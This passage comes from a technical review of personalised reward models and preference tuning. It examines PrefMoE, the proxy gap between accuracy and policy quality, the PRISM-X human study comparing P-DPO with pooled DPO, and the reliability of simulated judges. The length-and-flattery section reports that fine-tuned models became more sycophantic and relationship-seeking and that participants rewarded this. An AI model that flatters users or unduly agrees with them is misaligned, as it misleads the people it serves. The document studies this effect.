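and the predicted choice between two clips is the ordinary Bradley–Terry probability σ(R(c₁) − R(c₀)). The weights gₖ depend on the clip, and the annotator appears nowhere in the formula. If two people disagree about the same pair, the model gives both the same prediction. PrefMoE is therefore a single reward model with a more flexible network, although its developers present it as a way to represent annotators with different criteria. A true mixture averages the experts' probabilities, while PrefMoE averages their rewards.

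The strongest baseline is PrefMMT, which is the same network with one expert. Scores are averages over each group of tasks. The running and maze scores use a scale on which 100 is expert performance, and the object-handling scores are success rates.

| Tasks | Annotators | Reward for each moment separately | PrefMMT | PrefMoE | Gain over PrefMMT |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Running (6) | 100 | 60.7 | 77.4 | 83.5 | 6.1 |
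| Mazes (2) | 100 | 25.6 | 48.6 | 55.0 | 6.4 |
| Object handling (5) | 10 | 62.7 | 73.4 | 74.6 | 1.2 |

The paper reports PrefMoE's average on the running tasks as 84.3, but its six scores average 83.5. The text also describes PrefMMT as narrowly ahead on the medium maze, while the table shows PrefMoE ahead, 65.1 to 60.4. The choice of baseline affects the gain far more than these discrepancies do. PrefMoE gains 23 points on the running tasks over a simple model that scores each moment of a clip separately, but about 17 of those points come from better use of the whole clip, which PrefMMT already provides.

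Yuan and colleagues also varied the number of annotators from 10 to 100 while keeping the total number of comparisons fixed. They report that the gap between PrefMoE and PrefMMT was negligible at 10 annotators and wide at 100, the number used in the main running experiment, where the gap is six or seven points. The gap widened because PrefMMT's score fell while PrefMoE's hardly changed. They attribute this to the more varied criteria in a larger pool, which PrefMoE's different experts can fit.

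Careless labelling could produce the same pattern, because a larger pool brings in more inconsistent people as well as more kinds of taste. When another experiment flipped an extra 10% of the labels at random, PrefMoE lost about 3.4 points and PrefMMT about 6.8, which suggests that PrefMoE handles inconsistency well. Random flips don't reflect anyone's taste, so this resistance can't come from modelling taste. PrefMoE's extra experts also add parameters, and the experiments include no single-expert network of the same size.

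The simulator scores policies on running fast or reaching the goal, regardless of what each annotator wanted, which makes it even harder to attribute the result to differences in annotators' preferences. PrefMoE's gain is good evidence that a more robust reward model produces a better task policy from messy human labels, but not that any annotator got a policy closer to their own preferences.

### Pair accuracy and policy quality

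Ma and colleagues use the term "proxy gap" for the difference between a reward model's benchmark accuracy and the quality of the policy it produces. They compared reward models' benchmark scores with the results of best-of-n sampling and PPO, and report that scores on Personalized RewardBench correlate with policy quality significantly better than scores on other benchmarks. If so, the choice of test pairs affects how well a reward model's accuracy predicts policy quality.

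Other evidence suggests that the link is weak for personalised rewards. In *PEBS*, Raj cites a study connected with the personalisation benchmark Pref-LaMP. The study found rank correlations of only 0.08 to 0.31 between a reward model's accuracy and the accuracy of the resulting policy. A correlation of 0.08 means that the more accurate of two reward models gives the better policy about 53% or 54% of the time, depending on the type of rank correlation used. For 0.31 the figure is between 60% and 66%, compared with 50% by chance.

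VPL's rescaling improved the policies without changing pair accuracy. Two developers with identical reward functions could also end up with different policies if one maximised the average reward and the other used the MaxMin objective, which maximises the minimum.

Large differences in reward model accuracy can still affect the trained policy. Chakraborty and colleagues report the single reward model's pair accuracy and the resulting policy's win rate for two groups, school-level and expert. As the minority group's share fell from a half to one eleventh, accuracy on its choices dropped from 70.4% to 42.0%, and the policy's win rate for that group dropped from 52.0% to 45.1%. Across all eight pairs of figures (two groups at four ratios), the rank correlation between accuracy and win rate is 0.76, but it is only 0.3 among the five with accuracies between 66.8% and 72.8%. Eight noisy win rates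 can't establish a rule, but they are consistent with the idea that a twenty-point accuracy gap affects the policy's win rate, while a gap of a few points often doesn't show up in it.

The best personalised models gained between one and four points of accuracy in predicting human choices, and gains this small are a poor guide to policy quality. For example, VRF's 1.4-point lead on PRISM gives little reason to expect that new users would prefer responses from a policy trained on VRF. A method with no accuracy gain can still improve a policy through the scale of its rewards or the way it combines them. In both cases, testing for an improvement requires comparing the policies' responses.

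## Policies judged by the people they were trained for

Scripted users, scoring programs, a simulator and GPT-4 judged nearly all the policies described so far. In *PRISM-X*, Kirk, Liu and colleagues (2026) tested policies on the people whose choices had trained them. They invited back the 1,500 participants of PRISM, who had rated chatbot responses in late 2023. In September 2025, 530 of them, from 52 countries, returned, and each compared four models.

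| Model | Trained on PRISM choices | Information about the participant |
|---|---|---|
| Base | no | none |
| Pooled | yes | none |
| Personalised | yes | a learned embedding |
| Prompted | no | a written profile in the prompt |

The first three models use Llama 3.1 8B Instruct, a small open model from 2024. For the prompted model, Kirk and colleagues randomly assigned each participant to the 8B or a 70B version, with a profile that contained basic demographics, either alone or with a GPT-4o summary of the person's stated preferences, conversations and ratings.

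Each participant held four sets of conversations: on any subject, on something they valued, on a controversy, and on their emotional wellbeing, which PRISM had not covered. They typed one opening message, saw all four responses side by side and picked a favourite. They then talked to all four models for at least two minutes, ranked them, rated each from 0 to 100, and stated the most they would pay for a weekly subscription. The models appeared under neutral labels in random positions.

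### A latent variable in the policy

The personalised model has no separate reward model. Kirk and colleagues trained it with P-DPO, a method from Li, Zhou and colleagues (2024), in *Personalized Language Modeling from Personalized Human Feedback*. P-DPO extends Direct Preference Optimisation (DPO), which trains a policy π directly on comparisons by treating the change in a response's probability as its reward:

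r(x, y) = β log( π(y | x) / π₀(y | x) )

Here π₀ is the starting model, and β, which Kirk and colleagues set to 0.5, controls how far the policy may move from it. Suppose training has doubled the probability of response a and halved that of response b. The log ratios then differ by log 4, or 1.39. Multiplying by β gives a reward difference of 0.69, so the Bradley–Terry formula predicts that people choose response a 67% of the time. DPO adjusts the policy until such predictions fit people's choices.

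P-DPO gives the policy a second input, an embedding e that describes the user and sits in front of the prompt like ten extra words. The reward becomes r(x, y, e) = β log( π(y | x, e) / π₀(y | x) ). For a comparison in which user u preferred a to b, the loss is

−α log σ( r(x, a, e_u) − r(x, b, e_u) ) − (1 − α) log σ( r(x, a, e₀) − r(x, b, e₀) )

As in Personalized RM, the loss has two terms. One uses the user's own embedding, e_u, and the other uses a generic embedding, e₀, which the model also uses for anyone it has no data on. Kirk and colleagues weighted the terms equally (α = 0.5). If everyone had the same embedding, the loss would reduce to ordinary DPO, which they used to train the pooled model.

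In Llama 3.1 8B, ten word-sized vectors contain about 41,000 numbers, far too many to learn from one person's few dozen comparisons. P-DPO therefore builds each embedding from K shared components:

e_u = Σₖ w_uk Vₖ

All users share the components Vₖ, and only the K weights w_uk are personal, so with K = 10 the model learns ten numbers per person. These weights have the same role as z in VPL, but P-DPO has no encoder to infer them from a few answers, so it would need more training to adapt to someone new. The components are labeled "user clusters" in the list of training settings, but the model doesn't assign anyone to a single cluster.

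Li and colleagues proposed the method because they regard pooled training as majority voting, which can silence minorities. But PRISM participants wrote their own prompts, and a pooled model can also learn something about their tastes from those prompts. Kirk and colleagues suggest this as one reason their two fine-tuned models were so similar.

### How much the embedding added

On the opening message, participants chose the personalised model in 31.8% of trials, the pooled model in 28.5%, the base model in 22.0% and the prompted model in 17.7%. When they chose one of the two fine-tuned models, they chose the personalised one 53% of the time.

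The next table compares both fine-tuned models with the base model on four measures. Each odds ratio is the odds of choosing a fine-tuned model divided by the odds of choosing the base model. The share is the pooled model's advantage over the base model divided by the personalised model's, using logarithms for the odds ratios. The last column compares the personalised model directly with the pooled one, with p-values corrected for multiple comparisons.

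| Measure | Personalised over base | Pooled over base | Share from pooled training | Personalised against pooled |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Favourite opening response | odds × 1.46 | odds × 1.31 | 71% | p = .054 |
| Ranked first after the conversation | odds × 1.70 | odds × 1.60 | 89% | p = .31 |
| Rating, 0–100 | +5.78 | +4.33 | 75% | p = .035 |
| Weekly price, $0–10 | +$0.43 | +$0.33 | 77% | p = .052 |

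Pooled training therefore accounted for about three quarters of the gain in ratings, and the personal embedding added the other 1.46 points. The standard error on those 1.46 points is 0.68, so the 95% interval is about 0.1 to 2.8 points, and pooled training's share of the gain could be anywhere from roughly half to nearly all.

Ratings of individual conversations scatter by about 22 points around the statistical model's predictions, so a gap of 1.46 points implies that a participant would prefer the personalised model to the pooled one in about 52 of 100 conversations. In error-free trials, participants ranked the personalised model above the pooled one 51% of the time, with an interval from 49% to 53%. Against the base model, the personalised model won 59% of the time and the pooled model 58%.

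Participants also said which opening response felt most personalised to them. They picked the personalised model more often than the base model, but not significantly more often than the pooled one, which had no information about them. They picked the prompted model, which had their profile, least often. In 79% of trials, the response that felt most personal was also the favourite, so people seem largely to have called a response personal when they liked it.

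### Failed responses

The rating gap depends on how the analysis treats technical failures. In 6.7% of conversations, participants saw an error message in place of a response, mostly because no processor was free, and the pooled model failed more often than the others. A failure on the opening message cost a model about 56 rating points. Kirk and colleagues checked six ways of dealing with this:

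| Treatment of errors | Pooled over base | Personalised over base | Gap | Share from pooled training |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ignore them | 2.26 | 6.30 | 4.04 | 36% |
| Adjust for any error | 3.30 | 6.21 | 2.91 | 53% |
| Adjust separately for early and late errors (main analysis) | 4.33 | 5.78 | 1.45 | 75% |
| Drop the failed conversations | 5.33 | 6.23 | 0.90 | 86% |
| Drop every trial with an error | 5.55 | 6.23 | 0.68 | 89% |
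| Drop every participant who met an error | 5.79 | 6.20 | 0.41 | 93% |

The main analysis assumes that an error lowers every model's score by the same number of points. Dropping the affected trials avoids that assumption and leaves a gap of about one standard error. This may introduce a bias of its own, since late errors were more common in long conversations, which people may have enjoyed more. But the errors came from a shortage of processors, which is unrelated to the quality of a model's responses, so the error-free trials are probably the better guide. In those trials, the benefit of the embedding is below one point in a hundred.

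The gap in opening choices is more robust. In error-free trials, the odds ratios were 1.44 for the personalised model and 1.29 for the pooled one, nearly the same relative difference as in the main analysis. The best evidence that the embedding helps therefore comes from people's choice of an opening response, as the advantage was hard to detect by the end of the conversation.

### Length and flattery

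Fine-tuning also made the responses longer. Opening responses averaged 355 characters for the fine-tuned models, 306 for the base model and 262 for the prompted one, and each additional 100 characters multiplied the odds of being chosen by 1.57. At that rate, the 49 extra characters over the base model would raise the odds by a factor of about 1.25, which is most of the pooled model's 1.31.

After Kirk and colleagues adjusted for length, the pooled model's odds of being the favourite fell to 1.02 times the base model's, and the personalised model's fell to 1.14 times. They think the personalised model's remaining advantage suggests that the embedding captures tastes beyond a preference for long answers. The opening choices support this reading, but the rankings don't, because both models had the same odds ratio, 1.19, after the adjustment. In the ratings, the adjusted gains over the base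 model were 3.26 and 2.54 points, which halved the gap between the two fine-tuned models to 0.7. Adjusting for the length of a whole conversation may overcorrect, though, because people also talk longer with a model they like.

GPT-5.4 graded each conversation from 1 to 10 on four traits. Fine-tuning raised sycophancy (flattery and undue agreement) by 0.50 points, relationship-seeking (acting as a friend rather than a tool) by 0.63 and specificity by 0.46, and it slightly lowered opinionatedness. With length and the other traits held constant, each additional point of specificity was associated with a rating 4.9 points higher, compared with 2.3 for sycophancy and 1.1 for relationship-seeking.

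On average, people rated the fine-tuned models 6.9 points above the base and prompted models. Multiplying the change in each trait by its effect on ratings gives a rough breakdown of this gain: about 2.2 points from specificity, 1.9 from length, 1.1 from sycophancy and 0.7 from relationship-seeking. These are correlations, so the split is only suggestive, but sycophancy and relationship-seeking make up over a quarter of the explained gain. The personalised model had the highest average on both. Kirk and colleagues warn that people may reward such traits in a short test but be worse off with them over months.

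*Tailored to you* (2026), a Google DeepMind study, followed people for longer. For five days, 992 participants asked language models for advice. Some used a model without personalisation, and others used one with access to their earlier conversations or their answers to an intake survey. Several of the changes over time came mainly from repeated exposure to a model, personalised or not, although personalisation did affect how people sought advice and shared information. The experiment personalised the models through context, so it doesn't compare personalised with pooled training.

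### One model and one method

*PRISM-X* meets two of the three conditions for a fair comparison better than most experiments on reward models do. The pooled and personalised models started from the same network and learned from the same choices with the same training settings. Whether each model was well tuned is less clear, because Kirk and colleagues list only one setting for each. Ten components and an equal split between the personal and generic losses may not be the best setting for P-DPO, and a better one could widen the gap.

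The personalised model had more information about the participants than the other model, which gave it an advantage. It also benefited from being tested on people whose choices were in the training data, since a newcomer would get only the generic embedding. The gap between the two models is small despite both advantages. There is also little sign that participants' tastes had changed in the two years since they gave their ratings. When Kirk and colleagues showed them what they had written in 2023 about how an AI should behave, 92% agreed that it still represented their preferences.

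The experiment didn't test a pooled model with a profile in its prompt, so it can't show whether a written description could have provided the same small gain as the learned embedding. The prompted model was an untuned Llama with a profile, and participants rated it 3.6 points below the base model, partly because its answers were shorter. The 70B version scored six points lower than the 8B version, so the prompts may have worked badly with these models, and Kirk and colleagues expect prompting to work better on frontier systems. Giving some participants another person's embedding would have shown whether the gain depends on using their own.

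PRISM may also contain too little disagreement, or too few choices per person, to show the value of personalised training. Kirk and colleagues expected that training on people with contradictory wishes would make the pooled model worse for each of them, but found no sign of this. The experiment used a small model and short general conversations, which are a narrow basis for conclusions about personalised training as a whole. People might differ more over how a writing assistant should edit their work, for example.

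### Simulated participants

Kirk and colleagues repeated the experiment with GPT-4o playing each participant. It received the person's demographics, self-description and written wishes for AI behaviour. In one condition, it read the four conversations the real participant had held, then ranked the models. In the other, it held its own conversations with the four models before ranking them.

Kendall's τ measures the agreement between the simulated and the human ranking. Four models form six pairs, and τ is the number of pairs that both rankings put in the same order, minus the number they put in opposite orders, divided by six. It is 1 for identical rankings, 0 on average for random ones, and 0.67 for rankings that differ only in the order of two adjacent models. The share of pairs in the same order is (1 + τ)/2.

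| Ranking compared with the participant's own | Kendall's τ | Pairs in the same order | Same favourite |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o, reading the participant's conversations | 0.22 | 61% | 40% |
| GPT-4o, holding its own conversations | 0.11 | 56% | 32% |
| The participant's own ratings, turned into a ranking | 0.57 | 79% | 69% |
| Chance | 0 | 50% | 25% |

The third row, human self-consistency, is how often two reports by the same person on the same conversations agree. It gives a rough estimate of e, the chance that a choice doesn't reflect the person's taste. If errors in the two reports are independent, 79% agreement implies an e of about 0.12. But people gave the reports one after the other, so a momentary mood could affect both, and the true e may well be higher.

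Human inconsistency explains little of the simulator's shortfall. With e at 0.12, a judge with a perfect model of each participant's taste would agree with 88% of their pairwise choices. GPT-4o agreed with 61%, even when given the participant's conversations.

Averaged over 1,855 trials, the simulated rankings still matched the human ones closely. Kirk and colleagues estimated each model's chance of being ranked first, and the simulated and human estimates correlated at 0.99 in the reading condition and 0.98 in the conversing condition. But with only four models, these correlations mostly show that both sets of judges preferred the fine-tuned models to the other two. The human estimates were 0.31 for the personalised model and 0.30 for the pooled one. The typical error of the simulated estimates was 0.010 to 0.012, as large as that gap. In the reading condition, GPT-4o put the pooled model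 first, reversing the human order. The conversing condition kept the human order but agreed less with individual people, so getting the top two in the right order may have been luck.

List order affected the simulator far more than it affected people. In the conversing condition, GPT-4o ranked the model listed first as the best in 45% of trials and the one listed last in 7%. Among people, the share for each of the four positions was between 23% and 29%. Kirk and colleagues randomised the order, which keeps this bias from favouring any model on average. With a fixed order, it could give a large win rate to whichever policy came first.

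The simulated users also behaved differently from the real participants in conversation. GPT-5.4 graded their sycophancy at 3.4 out of 10, against 1.2 for the real participants. They often repeated details from their profiles word for word, and they resembled one another far more than real people did. The models in turn gave them more specific and more opinionated answers, so the simulated users and the real participants were judging different behaviour.

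### Gains that rest on a simulated judge

A simulated judge can be useful for detecting large differences that most people agree on, such as the gap between a fine-tuned model and an untuned one. Even if it agrees with each person only slightly more often than chance, it can still recover the average ranking, because its errors partly cancel over many trials. Those errors don't cancel in a test of personalisation, where the question is whether a response suits one person better than another.

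Judges that role-play from a profile may also favour personalised policies. If the policy and the judge use the same written description, the judge rewards responses for matching it, whether or not the person would care. In the MaxMin-RLHF experiment on Tulu2-7B, GPT-4 made the choices used for training and then judged the results, so the win rates measure how well the policy satisfied GPT-4's interpretation of each preference. *PRISM-X* gives a reason to discount such results, but it doesn't provide a fixed percentage by which to reduce them.

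GPT-4o is now an old model, and Kirk and colleagues note that they tested a common but simple form of simulation. Zhang, Liu and August (2026) found a similar problem with newer judges in *Re-Centering Humans in LLM Personalization*. They took 550 real conversations by 50 people, had models extract facts about each user, and used the relevant facts to personalise answers to new prompts. Human raters judged the personalised answer no better than a generic one in 54.6% of cases, while language-model judges widely rated the personalised answers better.

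An earlier stage of the same study points to a possible cause. Five models, including GPT-5.4 and Claude Sonnet 4.6, labeled which facts about a user should affect an answer. They agreed strongly with one another but marked 20% to 40% more facts as relevant than people did. A judge with that tendency would probably reward an answer for mentioning the user's job or hobby when a person would find it irrelevant. Agreement among model judges is therefore poor evidence that their judgments match people's.

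Zhang and colleagues tested answers written from extracted facts, not policies trained on one person's choices, so their result doesn't bear directly on the gap between personalised and pooled training. Their raters also seem to have judged on behalf of strangers, since the conversations came from existing datasets, whereas the participants in *PRISM-X* judged for themselves. Zhang and colleagues then trained reward models on the human ratings, which might have given them a better automatic judge, but the models' scores correlated only modestly with people's ratings.
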